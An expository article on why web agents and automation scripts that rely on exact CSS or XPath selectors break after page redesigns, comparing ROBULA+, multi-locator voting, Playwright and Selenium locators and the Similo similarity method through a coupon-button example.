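# Why web agents that depend on exact selectors break, and how role, proximity and text can identify page elements instead

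## How a page is described and where a task depends on a selector

A web agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. For each action, it has to pick out one element, such as a button or a text box, from the many on the page. In *Erratum*, Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021) counted about 1,500 nodes on the average page of the popular websites they studied. A person finds a shop's coupon button by looking for the words next to it, but programmers who automate websites have mostly relied on selectors, short expressions that pick out elements by their tag, their attributes or their place in the page's structure. A selector is exact and takes little computation, but it can stop finding the right element when the site's owner rearranges the page, and owners seldom warn the people whose programs depend on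 the old layout.

The problem is older than language models, but it now affects agents too. Some of the affected parts are easy to overlook: the procedures agents save for reuse, the data developers train them on, and the programs that grade them.

### The page as a tree

When a browser loads a page, it turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues (2012), in *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques*, describe it as a labelled, ordered, rooted tree. The labels are the HTML tags, and an element that sits inside another in the HTML becomes its child in the tree. Here is an invented shopping cart with three boxes in it:

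```html
<div id="cart">
  <div>Blue kettle, 1 item</div>
  <div>Standard delivery</div>
  <div>
    <label>Coupon code <input></label>
    <button>Apply</button>
  </div>
</div>
```

A script that redeems coupons at this shop might store the button as `#cart > div:nth-child(3) > button`. From left to right, `#cart` matches the element whose ID is "cart", `>` moves down to a child, `div:nth-child(3)` matches a div only if it is the third child of its parent, and the last part matches a button directly inside that div. None of these conditions concerns what the button is for. The CSS Working Group, which maintains this notation, defines a selector as a true-or-false test on an element in a tree. The browser runs the test over the tree and returns the elements that pass.

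XPath is another language for selecting page elements, with a syntax that resembles a file path. Brisset and colleagues give three XPaths that find the same submit button in a small form. The XPath `/form/input[2]` identifies the button by its position, `/form/input[@value="Send"]` by its text, and `input[@type="submit"]` by its input type. Adding a field above the button breaks the first, changing the button's text breaks the second, and adding another submit button makes the third ambiguous.

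A locator is any stored description used to find an element again, and a selector is one kind. Other kinds use the accessibility tree, a simplified structure that the browser builds from the DOM for screen readers and similar software. According to *Accessibility tree*, an entry in MDN's reference for web developers, each object in this tree has a role (what kind of control it is), a name, sometimes a description, and a state such as checked or collapsed. In an example from the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, the HTML `<button>Post Comment</button>` becomes an object with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable".

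*Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from W3C, the main standards body for the web, sets out a fixed procedure for computing an element's accessible name. The browser first looks for other elements that the developer has designated as labels with the attribute `aria-labelledby`, then for a name in the attribute `aria-label`, then for a native label such as the `<label>` in the cart. If it finds none of these, it uses the element's own content if the role allows that, and otherwise a tooltip. So the text box in the cart has the name "Coupon code" and the button has the name "Apply". The name need not be visible. If a developer added `aria-label="Apply coupon"` to the button, the accessibility tree would change but the page would look the same.

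### A redesign, and a definition of robustness

Suppose that the shop starts to sell gift cards and puts a box for them above the coupon box:

```html
<div id="cart">
  <div>Blue kettle, 1 item</div>
  <div>Standard delivery</div>
  <div>
    <label>Gift card number <input></label>
    <button>Apply</button>
  </div>
  <div>
    <label>Coupon code <input></label>
    <button>Apply</button>
  </div>
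</div>
```

The third child of the cart is now the gift-card box. The stored selector still matches exactly one button, which has the right word on it, and the script presses it without an error. The coupon code has not been submitted, so the customer may well pay full price.

Brisset and colleagues, who work on repairing broken automation scripts, have a definition that makes this failure precise. Let D be a page and E the set of elements that somebody wants to find on it. A locator is a pair made up of a descriptor, loc, and an evaluation function, eval, which takes a descriptor and a page and returns a set of elements. The pair is a locator of E on D if

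`eval(loc, D) = E`

A change that turns D into a new page, mut(D) = D′, counts as a mutation if scripts written for D ought still to work on D′. The locator is robust to that mutation if

`eval(loc, mut(D)) ≈ E`

where the sign ≈ means that the two sets have the same size and that their members pair off as semantically equivalent, like the same menu item on both versions of a page.

In the cart, loc is the string `#cart > div:nth-child(3) > button`, eval is the browser's selector engine, and E contains one element, the coupon button. Adding the gift-card box is a mutation because a coupon script should still work afterward. On the new page, eval returns one element, so the sizes match, but that element redeems gift cards. It is not equivalent to the coupon button, so the locator is not robust to this mutation.

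Robustness in this sense is always relative to a particular change. The same selector would still have worked if the shop had put the new box below the coupon box or reworded the button to "Use code". A locator that matches a button named "Apply" fails under the rewording. After the gift-card redesign, it returns two buttons where E has one, which also violates the definition, though a program can at least detect that there is an extra match.

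Much depends on how ≈ is judged, which Brisset and colleagues admit is partly subjective. When they labelled matches by hand, they found links, often sign-in links, that appeared in several places on a page and arguably meant the same thing. They looked at each link's surroundings and counted a match with a copy in another place as wrong. The two "Apply" buttons are a clearer case because they do different things, but here too only their surroundings distinguish them.

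The failure is hard to avoid because the descriptor is the only information about the old page that the script has when it runs on the new one. This descriptor includes the number three but not the words "Coupon code". Brisset and colleagues therefore separate writing a robust locator from repairing a broken one. During repair, the old page is still available, so a program can compare its tree with the new page's.

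### Missed matches and wrong matches

A locator can fail in two ways: it can find nothing (a missed match) or find the wrong element (a wrong match). Brisset and colleagues call these "no-match" and "mismatch", and hold that a missed match is always preferable because it alerts the developer. The coupon selector produces a wrong match. If the redesign had replaced the cart's ID, the result would have been a missed match, and somebody would probably have fixed the script that day.

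Krosnick and Oney observed both kinds in *Understanding the Challenges and Needs of Programmers Writing Web Automation Scripts*, a study in which they asked 15 programmers to automate tasks on commercial websites. Two of those working on Google Hotels used the browser's "Copy selector" command and got a chain of `nth-child` steps beginning with the ID `#ow28`. The site generates a new ID each time the page loads, so the selector matched nothing on the next run. Even though this failure was visible, one participant spent 20 minutes on it and the other ten before the study's facilitator explained the cause.

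A selector can match the wrong element from its first run, even if the site hasn't changed. Three participants selected the hotel search box by its classes, `.whsOnd.zHQkBf`, without noticing that several input fields shared them and that the first was disabled. Their scripts typed into the disabled field, no text appeared, and no message explained why. A fourth participant had picked `[aria-label="Enter your destination"]` on a whim and avoided the problem, because the working field had that label and the disabled one didn't.

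### Where selectors enter an agent's task

A task, saved procedure or grading program is selector-bound if it works only while a given selector still finds the intended element. Recorded actions are the most familiar example. Software testers have long written scripts that click through a site to check that it works, and *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (2025) notes that tiny changes in the design or the browser's environment can stop such a script until somebody repairs it by hand.

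An agent can act on a page without using selectors. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, can present the page to the agent as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, with a number before each element. The command `click [1582]` presses the button currently listed as `[1582] Add to Cart`. The environment generates these numbers as it walks through the tree, so they apply to the page at that moment.

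The dependence returns when the agent saves what it did as a skill, a procedure learned on a site and stored for reuse, often as a short program. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) examines skills that refer to elements by such temporary numbers. The page may reload or update after a skill's first action, and the numbers in its later steps then point to other elements or to nothing. The skill may fail silently, throw an error or act on the wrong element, all within a single run and without any redesign. *SkillWeaver* (2025), a system whose agents write their skills as code, guards against the more ordinary dependence on CSS selectors. If the code contains them, the model receives an error message with instructions to use lookups by role, such as `get_by_role`. On the redesigned cart, a lookup for a button named "Apply"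 would find two. The message also recommends `.nth()`, which chooses among several matches by their order, so the skill can again depend on position.

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) treat such breakage as the agent's version of the tester's problem. Their benchmark includes a "Perceptual Shift", which changes a page's layout, DOM structure and attributes but not the task or the functions it needs. They also note that a test script runs its steps unconditionally, whereas an agent chooses when to call a skill and so may call a sound one on a page where it no longer applies.

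Training data can also depend on selectors. *Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of tasks on real websites, labels each action as a target element and an operation, for example a particular button and "click", and the model learns to predict the next pair from the current page and the actions so far. Datasets record the target in different ways. *WebChain* (2026), with 31,725 recorded sessions, keeps the element's XPath, CSS selectors, inner text and screen position, along with copies of the DOM before and after the action. A sample entry in *Beyond Pixels* (2025), for the British government's website, includes one selector that identifies the fifteenth item of a navigation menu by position and another, `#search-main-ec8e678d`, whose ending looks machine-generated.

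Such a label keeps its meaning only if someone saved the page. Mind2Web stored a snapshot for each step. The raw data of its successor, Mind2Web-Live, identify pages only by web address, and according to *Region4Web* (2026) those pages have since changed so much that nobody can recover their original structure. If a developer paired the old coupon selector with today's cart, the training example would teach a model to press the gift-card button when asked to "use my coupon".

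The checker, the program that grades the agent, is the least obvious of the three places where a task can depend on a selector. WebArena's checkers compare the agent's answer with an expected text, check the final web address, or inspect the state of the website, which can involve reading the page itself. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which follows the same protocol, describes how the checker uses locators to extract information from designated elements after the agent has finished, then compares it with the correct values. A checker that looked for the discount in the third box of the cart would, after the redesign, read the gift-card box, find no discount and fail an agent that did everything right. This is less likely in WebArena than on a live site, because WebArena's websites are fixed copies that researchers can reset to the same starting state. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute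 Paradigm* (2026) reports that a later revision, WebArena Verified, nonetheless replaced these checks with evaluators of the agent's response and of the browser's network traffic.

### In what sense this is overfitting

A selector can fail in much the same way as an overfitted statistical model, which has picked up accidental features of its sample and so does well on that sample but badly on anything new. The selector's sample is a single version of a single page. The coupon box came third only because of the layout on the day somebody wrote the script. The task depends on the box taking coupons, which the selector doesn't record. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) describes how a site's front end can change considerably, for example to improve its design, so that locators go out of date even though the site's functions stay the same.

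Researchers who extract data from websites encountered this problem early. Ferrara and colleagues describe wrappers, the programs that collect the data, as "tightly bound" to the structure of the pages they extract from. Many XPaths can extract the same information from a page, and Ferrara and colleagues report that some researchers propose choosing the one least affected by likely changes to the page. This resembles choosing among statistical models that fit the data equally well.

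"Overfitting" is only an analogy for a handwritten script, since nobody trained the selector on anything. A model trained on traces full of class names and positions could literally overfit to them, but confirming this would take evidence from trained agents on changed pages. Not every selector is fragile, either. Krosnick and Oney looked through archived pages and found that the ID of Amazon's search box, `#twotabsearchtextbox`, worked on versions going back to July 2010.

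There are four broad ways to address the problem. One is to write better selectors, for instance with ROBULA+, an algorithm that refines a crude XPath step by step until it returns only the desired element. Another is to combine several signals, such as an element's role, its nearness to the words "Coupon code" and the similarity of its text. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) describes a related method, Similo, which compares fourteen properties of the stored element with those of each candidate and returns the most similar candidate. A third is for the agent to reread the page before every action instead of using stored addresses. The fourth, which applies to grading, is to check the shop's own records instead of the page to see whether the order received the discount.

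## The case for exact selectors

Most defenders of exact selectors are software testers and people who extract data in bulk. They accept that selectors break, but argue that badly chosen ones cause most of the failures and that looser methods give up too much.

Testers who run the same script after every change to a site want it to fail only when something is wrong with the site. A selector always returns the same elements from the same page, so a tester can reproduce a failure and read the selector to see which condition no longer holds. A language model asked to find the coupon button might pick different elements on two runs, and a tester can't check its choice by reading one line of code.

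### What selectors save an agent

Cost matters most when an agent repeats the same steps hundreds of times. In *WebLists*, Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks on the websites of 50 cloud-computing companies, such as extracting every job posting from a careers page. In their own agent, BardeenAgent, a language model first navigates the site and extracts the first item of the list, while the software converts the temporary numbers of the elements the model uses into CSS selectors. The agent then turns the recorded actions into a program that loops over all the items.

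The second phase usually needs no further model calls, however long the list is. An agent that decides afresh for each item needs a model call every time, and any of those decisions can be wrong. If each decision had a 99% chance of being right, the agent would get through 100 items without a mistake in only 37% of runs.

BardeenAgent has two ways to write a selector. The one that takes less compute samples several strategies (parent and child, position, classes and IDs, other attributes), discards the candidates that don't match, and joins the rest with commas. For the "Next page" link of a blog, this gives `a.load-more, #blog > a:last-child`. A comma in CSS means "or", so the selector still finds the link if only one half works. But if one half starts matching a different link while the other still works, the selector returns both links.

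For a list, the agent finds the closest common ancestor of a few sample items and takes that ancestor's children. This goes wrong when headings come between the items or when a careers page groups its jobs by department. The agent then prompts a second model for a selector, giving it the goal, the columns wanted, a description of the list and the ancestor's HTML.

BardeenAgent found 66% of the rows that the researchers' reference scripts extracted. Without the model that writes its selectors, it found 36%. Wilbur, the best of the other agents, found 31%. BardeenAgent cost more per task than Wilbur (44 cents against 29) but less per correct row (1.07 cents against 4.55). OpenAI's Operator, which the researchers tried only on job postings, found 8% of them and took a median of nine minutes per site. BardeenAgent was less precise than Wilbur, with 72% of its rows correct against 82%, partly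 because selectors that were too general pulled in irrelevant items.

Most of the researchers work for Bardeen, which sells web automation. The agents they compared ran largely on GPT-4 Turbo, so the gap may be different with current models. BardeenAgent also ran each program right after recording it, so its selectors only had to work on the rest of the list, which is much easier than working on the same website a year later.

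### Test identifiers

The simplest way to make a selector last is to get the site's developers to agree to it. HTML lets them add attributes of their own to any element, provided that the name starts with `data-`, and by default these don't affect how the page looks or works. Many teams use one called `data-testid` to label elements for their tests:

```html
<button data-testid="apply-coupon">Apply</button>
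```

The tester's selector is then `[data-testid="apply-coupon"]`. The developers can move, restyle or reword the button, as long as the identifier stays on whichever element submits the coupon. If somebody removes the identifier by accident, the tests fail and the team puts it back.

A test identifier outlasts a class name only because someone has promised to maintain it, and an agent on someone else's site has no such promise. A shop may never have added test identifiers, may strip them from its public pages, or may rename them when it changes its own tests. Bohra and colleagues claim that most websites use obfuscated markup and changing identifiers, though they don't give a measurement.

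Ordinary IDs can do almost as well when developers choose them with care. In *ROBULA+*, Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2016) cite their earlier study, in which fewer than 2% of 459 ID-based locators broke between releases, compared with 58% of 791 XPaths. They blame the tools that generated most of those XPaths, because these tools tend to spell out a path through the page. They designed the ROBULA+ algorithm to generate better XPaths automatically.

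### How ROBULA+ builds an XPath

ROBULA+ takes a page and a target element. It begins with `//*`, which matches every element on the page, and makes more specific versions of it in a fixed order:

1. Replace the `*` with the target's tag name, as in `//button`.
2. Add the element's ID.
3. Add its text.
4. Add one other attribute.
5. Add a combination of attributes.
6. Add its position among its siblings.
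7. Add a level above it, giving `//*/*`.

The algorithm tests these candidates in order and returns the first that matches only the target. It queues those that also match other elements and refines each in the same way, always at the topmost level of the expression. Every condition comes from the target or one of its ancestors, so every candidate matches the target and the algorithm only has to test whether it matches anything else.

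Leotta and colleagues based the order on what they had seen break. They put IDs and text early because these had lasted well, and position late because it depends on the page's structure. Adding a level comes last because a shorter expression should depend on less of the page.

ROBULA+ also tries attributes in order, starting with `name`, then `class`, `title`, `alt` and `value`, then any others in the order they appear in the page. It never uses attributes on its blacklist. The blacklist includes `href` and `src`, which often contain file paths; `onclick`, which contains program code; and `tabindex`, which can change when somebody inserts another element earlier on the page.

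The search always ends, because in the worst case it produces the full path from the root, but the number of possible expressions grows exponentially. If the target is h levels deep and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets of conditions available at each level, counting upward from the target, the number is

`Σ (i = 1 to h) 2^(|P₁| + … + |Pᵢ| + i)`

because each condition can be present or absent and each level can have a tag name or a star. A target two levels deep, with three conditions on itself and one on its parent, has 2⁴ + 2⁶ = 80 possible expressions. ROBULA+ usually finds an answer long before it has tried them all, and took 0.17 seconds per element on average.

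Leotta and colleagues tested ROBULA+ on eight open-source web applications, including a bug tracker and a meeting-room booking system. They chose 1,110 elements that existed in two major releases and paired the old and new versions by hand. Then they generated XPaths on the older release and ran them on the newer one. Full paths from the root broke for 871 elements, and paths from the nearest ID broke for 557. The default locators of Selenium IDE, a popular tool for recording browser tests, broke for 248. ROBULA+ locators broke for 91, or 8%.

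They also switched off parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without text, the number of broken XPaths rose from 91 to 246, by far the largest increase. Requiring every expression to name a tag raised the number to 138, partly because developers had changed some elements' tags, such as from `b` to `span`. The number rose to 123 without the blacklist and to 118 without the order of attributes. So the most robust exact selectors in this comparison got much of their robustness from the text on the page.

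XPaths that rely on text can break when the text changes. In the paper's running example, the target is a mobile number in a table of personal details, and ROBULA+ returns `//*[contains(text(),'123456789')]`. This XPath still works after a row for gender is added, but it fails for any user with a different phone number. The Firefox add-on for ROBULA+ therefore lets testers stop it from using text. In one of the eight applications, an address book, ROBULA+ did worse than its predecessor (ten broken XPaths against six) because the wording of some links had changed.

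The 8% is probably optimistic for the open web. The applications date from 2008 to 2014, and Leotta and colleagues expect different results on pages built largely in JavaScript. They think the difference would affect all kinds of XPath alike, though.

### Learning which attributes change

ROBULA+ uses the same order of attributes and the same blacklist on every site. *Sidereal*, by Leotta and Ricca, replaces these fixed rules with statistical estimates of how fragile each HTML property is, learned from earlier versions of the application under test. If a shop had changed its class names in each of its last four releases but left its `title` attributes alone, ROBULA+ would still try `class` first, whereas an estimate from the shop's own history would favour `title`.

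The idea fits an earlier proposal by Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015), whose *Meta-Heuristic Generation of Robust XPath Locators for Web Testing* treated writing a robust XPath as exploring a graph. One can picture each candidate expression as a point and each refinement as a link to another, so a program can search for a robust expression instead of stopping at the first unique one.

In a test on six applications with 611 locators, SIDEREAL had 55% fewer broken locators than ROBULA+ and took hundredths of a second per locator. But it needs old versions of the site, which a company's testers have but an agent on its first visit to a shop doesn't, unless it can find archived copies. Its estimates also assume that the next release will resemble the earlier ones, which is least likely in a complete redesign.

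### Letting several selectors vote

If different selectors break for different reasons, a program can store several for each element and let them vote. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015), in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*, combined five, written by ROBULA+ and four other methods. On the new page, only a selector that matches exactly one element has a vote. Each selector has a weight w between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that it is right. An element e with votes from n selectors gets the score

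`v(e) = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ)`

and the element with the highest score wins.

In the phone-number example, three of the five selectors point to the third row of the table, which holds the user's gender in the new version. The other two match the number itself. With a weight of 0.5 for every selector, gender wins by 0.875 to 0.75. Leotta and colleagues then set the weights by hand, giving 0.25 to the full path and 0.5 to the path from the nearest ID, because these tend to break, and 0.9 to each of the other three. With these weights, the phone number wins by 0.99 to 0.9625.

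The score is the chance that at least one of an element's voters is right, provided that the voters make their mistakes independently, which the three selectors that depend on the third row clearly don't. Leotta and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that the element is the right one. But at most one of the two elements can be right, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.95.

In tests on 675 elements from six of the eight applications, the weighted vote still did better than ROBULA+ alone, failing for 55 elements against 78. Leotta and colleagues set the weights for each application from the selectors' record on the other five. Of the 55 failures, 30 were missed matches and 25 were wrong matches. Voting added little time. In the slowest of three test suites, the browser evaluated 660 XPaths instead of 132, and the run took 87.8 seconds instead of 84.6.

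Part of the improvement may come from a weak comparison, since the vote used a preliminary version of ROBULA+. The finished version, published a year later, broke for only 61 elements on the same releases of the six applications. A vote that included the finished version might also do better, but its advantage over one good selector could be smaller than it first appeared.

No weighting can help when every selector is wrong, as all five were for 46 of the 675 elements (7%) on the open-source applications. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* applied the same limit to 598 elements on 40 popular websites, counting a vote as correct if any of its selectors was. The vote still failed for 146 elements, or 24%. According to Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, the old and new pages were 12 to 60 months apart, so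 this was a hard test.

### The coupon button again

These methods give different results on the redesigned cart, which has a gift-card box above the coupon box. Suppose the page also has a "Search" button in its header and each selector was written before the redesign.

| Method | Selector | Result on the new page |
|---|---|---|
| Position | `#cart > div:nth-child(3) > button` | Gift-card button |
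| ROBULA+ | `//*[contains(text(),'Apply')]` | Both "Apply" buttons |
| XPath written by hand | `//div[label[contains(.,'Coupon code')]]/button` | Coupon button |
| Test identifier | `[data-testid="apply-coupon"]` | Coupon button |
| Vote | Three selectors by position, two by the text "Apply" | Gift-card button |

Positional selectors can also match the wrong element on real sites. Kluge and Stocco describe a selector that matched a link for calling the company on Zoom's homepage in September 2022. After a redesign four months later, the same selector matched the "Support" button.

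ROBULA+ also fails, even though it works as designed. It first tries `//button`, rejects it because it also matches the search button, and settles on the text "Apply", which is unique on the old page but not on the new one. Selenium's standard lookup returns the first match without an error, so the script would press the gift-card button. ROBULA+ can't use the label beside each button, because it draws only on the target and its ancestors. It wouldn't use a test identifier here either, because it tries text before attributes.

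A person who knows what the button is for can write an XPath that uses the label, which works until the shop changes "Coupon code" to "Promo code". The test identifier still works after both changes if the developers keep their agreement. But if a developer copied the coupon box to make the gift-card box and forgot to change the identifier, the selector would match two buttons again.

The vote picks the wrong button because selectors that rely on the same kind of information fail together. Both text-based selectors now match two buttons, so neither has a vote. All three positional selectors match the gift-card button, which scores 0.9625 with the weights that Leotta and colleagues set by hand. Changing those weights can't help, because no selector votes for the coupon button. If the handwritten XPath were added with a weight of 0.9, the coupon button would still lose, 0.9 to 0.9625. Adding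 the test identifier as well, also at 0.9, would raise the coupon button's score to 0.99, enough to win.

A wrong vote can also cause errors in later releases. After each vote, Leotta and colleagues' method rewrites every stored selector that disagrees with the result. In their tests, 848 of 914 such repairs were correct. In the cart example, the method would rewrite the two text-based selectors to find the gift-card button, so all five selectors would already point to the wrong element when the next release arrived.

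## The case for combining role, proximity and text

A program can look for the coupon button much as a customer would, by its role, its text and its proximity to something recognisable, such as a label. Supporters of this approach expect these signals to change less often than an element's place in the DOM, because they relate to what the element is for. A shop can add a box, rename its classes or wrap the button in more divs without customers noticing, but moving the button away from the coupon field would make it harder to use.

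They also expect the signals to change at different times. Suppose, using invented figures, that between two releases an element has a 5% chance of changing its role, a 20% chance of changing its text and a 10% chance of changing its neighbours. If the changes are independent, a locator that needs all three signals to stay the same fails for about 32% of elements. A locator that needs only two to stay the same, whichever two they are, fails for about 3%.

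It is doubtful that these signals fail independently. When a shop translates its pages, the text on a button and the label beside it change at the same time. In the vote among selectors, the three that relied on position also failed together.

Makers of testing tools, researchers who repair test scripts and researchers who train agents have each developed parts of this approach, and they compute the signals differently.

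### How a program computes each signal

The browser works out an element's role from its HTML tag unless the developer has specified another. A `<button>` has the role "button", an `<h3>` is a heading, and an `<input type="checkbox">` is a checkbox. A developer who builds a button from a plain `<div>` can add `role="button"`, one of the ARIA attributes that describe elements to screen readers. The simplest comparison gives 1 if two roles are the same and 0 if they differ. Another might give a score between 0 and 1 when a button has become a link, since designers often make the two look alike. Role rarely identifies an element by itself, but it excludes most of the page, including any paragraph that contains the word "apply".

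The accessible name is a good choice of text to compare because browsers compute it using a fixed W3C procedure. The coupon button's accessible name is "Apply".

The program can then compare spelling or meaning. For spelling, the usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If that number is d and the longer text has L characters, a simple similarity score is

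`sim = 1 − d / L`

Edit distance works well for small corrections but ignores meaning. "Apply now" is four insertions away from "Apply" and scores 0.56, while "Reply" is two substitutions away and scores 0.60. "Redeem" shares no letters with "Apply" and scores 0.

To compare meaning, a program can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

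`sim = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)`

"Apply" and "Redeem" can then score well above 0. But a one-word label gives the model little context ("Apply" might concern a coupon or a job), and words with opposite meanings, such as "add" and "remove", often get similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences.

Proximity needs a reference point, or anchor, such as the label "Coupon code". The program can measure an element's distance from the anchor in pixels, using the on-screen rectangles the browser provides, or in steps through the DOM. The coupon button is two steps from its label, one up to the box they share and one down. The gift-card button is four steps from the same label, because the path goes up to the cart and down into the other box.

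Neither pixel distance nor step count is always better. Pixel distances change with the width of the window, and on a phone the gift-card button might end up directly above the words "Coupon code". Step counts stay the same on a phone but change when a developer wraps the label in another div. Both measures require the program to find the anchor label first, so a change to that label can affect the search for the button.

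### Role and relative locators in testing tools

Testers can already use these signals without computing a score. Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling a browser from code, can find the coupon button with `page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Apply' })`. Playwright's *Locators* guide recommends role locators over CSS and XPath because they are closer to how users and assistive software interpret the page. Playwright repeats the lookup before each action, so a script still works if the page replaces the button with a new copy between two steps.

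The tutorial *Browser tests* notes that if a role locator can't find a button, a screen-reader user probably can't either, so the failed test has also uncovered an accessibility problem. But relying on accessible names can mislead a tester. WebCrawlerAPI's *How to fix Playwright locator failures caused by hidden accessibility names?* describes a lookup for a button named "Save" that finds nothing even though the button is visible, because its accessible name differs from the text on the screen.

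On the redesigned cart, Selenium's standard lookup would return the first "Apply" button, while Playwright raises an error. Playwright's locators are strict, so an action meant for one element fails if several match. Testers can override this with `.first()` or `.nth()`, but Playwright's documentation advises against it.

A tester can avoid the error by first narrowing the search to the right box:

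```js
page.locator('#cart > div')
    .filter({ hasText: 'Coupon code' })
    .getByRole('button', { name: 'Apply' })
```

This finds only the coupon button, both before and after the redesign. It uses all three signals, with the shared box as the test of proximity, but it still depends on the ID `cart`. Because every signal must match, it misses the button if the shop renames the button "Redeem" or the label "Promo code". Playwright calls test identifiers the most resilient choice, but argues for role locators because they test what users depend on.

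Selenium, an older library for the same purpose, added relative locators in version 4. These find an element above, below, to the left of, to the right of or near another element. Fortner (2023), in *Selenium 4 Relative Locators*, says it is more natural to ask for the element below the image than for an input inside a div with a certain ID. According to DZone, "near" means at most 50 pixels away, and Selenium measures this from the rectangles the browser returns.

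Relative locators can still depend on a selector, because the anchor needs a locator too. Selenium's *Locator strategies* suggests finding an email field by looking for an input near its label, but the example finds the label by its ID, `lbl-email`. Selenium's Python reference also uses an ID for the anchor in an example that finds a paragraph above another element. If a redesign changes the ID, the script fails even though the field and label are still side by side.

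Playwright has similar conditions and allows the anchor to be text, as in `button:near(:text("Coupon code"))`. Playwright's *Other locators* warns that a layout change of one pixel can produce a different match. For example, a button no longer counts as near if it moves from 50 to 51 pixels away. "Right of" ignores vertical position, so if the two "Apply" buttons are in the same column, both count as being to the right of "Coupon code". Playwright sorts the matches by distance, which would put the coupon button first, but it recommends taking the closest match only when that is obviously the right one, as in a list of similar elements.

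### Adding the signals up

A score can replace these absolute conditions with degrees. The program stores a description of the target, compares every candidate element e on the new page with it, and computes

`S(e) = Σ wᵢ · simᵢ(e, target)`

Here simᵢ is the similarity on signal i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that signal. The candidate with the highest score is selected. An element can lose points on one signal and still be selected, whereas an absolute condition would rule out any element that failed it.

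In this example, which uses invented numbers, the weights for finding the coupon button are 0.3 for role, 0.4 for text and 0.3 for proximity. The proximity score is e^(−d/100), where d is the distance in pixels from the label "Coupon code", so it falls smoothly from 1 as the distance grows. The coupon button is 20 pixels from the label, and the gift-card button is 180 pixels from it.

| Candidate | Role | Text | Proximity | Score |
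|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon button, "Apply" | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Gift-card button, "Apply" | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Coupon button after renaming, "Redeem" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

After the first redesign, the two buttons have the same role and text, and proximity puts the coupon button ahead by 0.20. If the shop then renames that button "Redeem", its lead shrinks to 0.04 (0.79 to 0.75).

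The text similarity of 0.6 has to come from comparing meanings. Edit distance would give 0, which would lower the coupon button's score to 0.55. The program would then press the gift-card button, and the customer wouldn't get the discount. The same would happen with any text similarity below about 0.51.

Now suppose the shop also changes the label to "Promo code", and the program finds no anchor. Both buttons then get a proximity score of 0. Even with the comparison of meanings, the gift-card button scores 0.70 and the coupon button 0.54. The program picks the wrong button because two signals have changed at once.

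### Similo

Similo is the best-documented weighted score for finding web elements again. It considers only the visible elements of the new page. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* gives its fourteen properties and their weights:

| Property | How Similo compares it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, ID, `name` attribute | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | 1.5 |
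| Visible text | Edit distance | 1.5 |
| Text of nearby elements | Share of words in common | 1.5 |
| Whether it is a button | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Class, link address, alternative text, full XPath, XPath from an ID | Edit distance | 0.5 |
| Position on the screen | 1 at the same place, falling to 0 at 100 pixels | 0.5 |
| Area, ratio of width to height | Closeness of the two values | 0.5 |

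The highest possible Similo score is 12. Similo doesn't use accessibility roles, though the tag and the button test do a similar job. The tag, the button test, the visible text and the nearby text account for at most 5 of the 12 points, and the ID and the `name` attribute account for another 3. Because Similo uses more than role, proximity and text, its results can't show how well those three signals would work by themselves.

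Similo's developers gave every property a starting weight of 1, then added 0.5 for those they expected to be stable and subtracted 0.5 for the rest. For tags, they relied on an earlier study of what changes between releases. They put visible and nearby text in the stable group because people use these to find their way around a page, which is a plausible reason but not a measurement. They did not tune the weights on the test websites, so the result doesn't come from fitting the weights to those pages.

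Unlike a vote, Similo can give partial credit for a property that has changed. Between two versions of YouTube's homepage, the "History" link moved from third to fifth in the menu and the surrounding HTML changed. The link's old full XPath no longer leads to it, so that XPath would contribute nothing in a vote. Similo compares the old and new XPaths as text and gives 0.41 for their similarity. The XPath from an ID adds 0.33, the tag and the visible text add 1 each, and the class adds nothing. With equal weights across these five properties, the link would score 2.74 out of 5, although only its tag and visible text stayed the same.

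The developers tested Similo on the same 598 elements as the vote, which they had picked by hand from archived homepages.

| Method | Failures out of 598 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full XPath | 473 | 79% |
| XPath from an ID | 354 | 59% |
| Selenium IDE | 279 | 47% |
| ROBULA+ | 211 | 35% |
| Best possible vote of five selectors | 146 | 24% |
| Similo | 72 | 12% |

Similo failed half as often as even the best possible vote. It did better on 24 websites and worse on four, where the vote found only one more element. Similo took about three milliseconds per element, a small delay given that a click often takes hundreds.

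The test doesn't cover the important case of a target that has been removed, because every target still existed on the new page. Similo returns the best candidate, however poor, unless the user sets a minimum score. Its developers don't mention setting one in their test, so all 72 failures were presumably wrong matches. Similo fails far less often than the selectors, but its failures may be harder to notice.

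On the coupon page, Similo would probably find the right button. The gift-card button now occupies the coupon button's old place in the DOM and on the screen. If the coupon button has moved down by 60 pixels, it loses 0.3 points on position and a negligible amount on its XPaths. But the coupon button is near the words "Coupon code" and the gift-card button is near "Gift card number", and a difference in word overlap of about a fifth is enough to outweigh those losses. The result depends on how large an area counts as nearby, because an area that includes both boxes would give the two buttons almost the same words.

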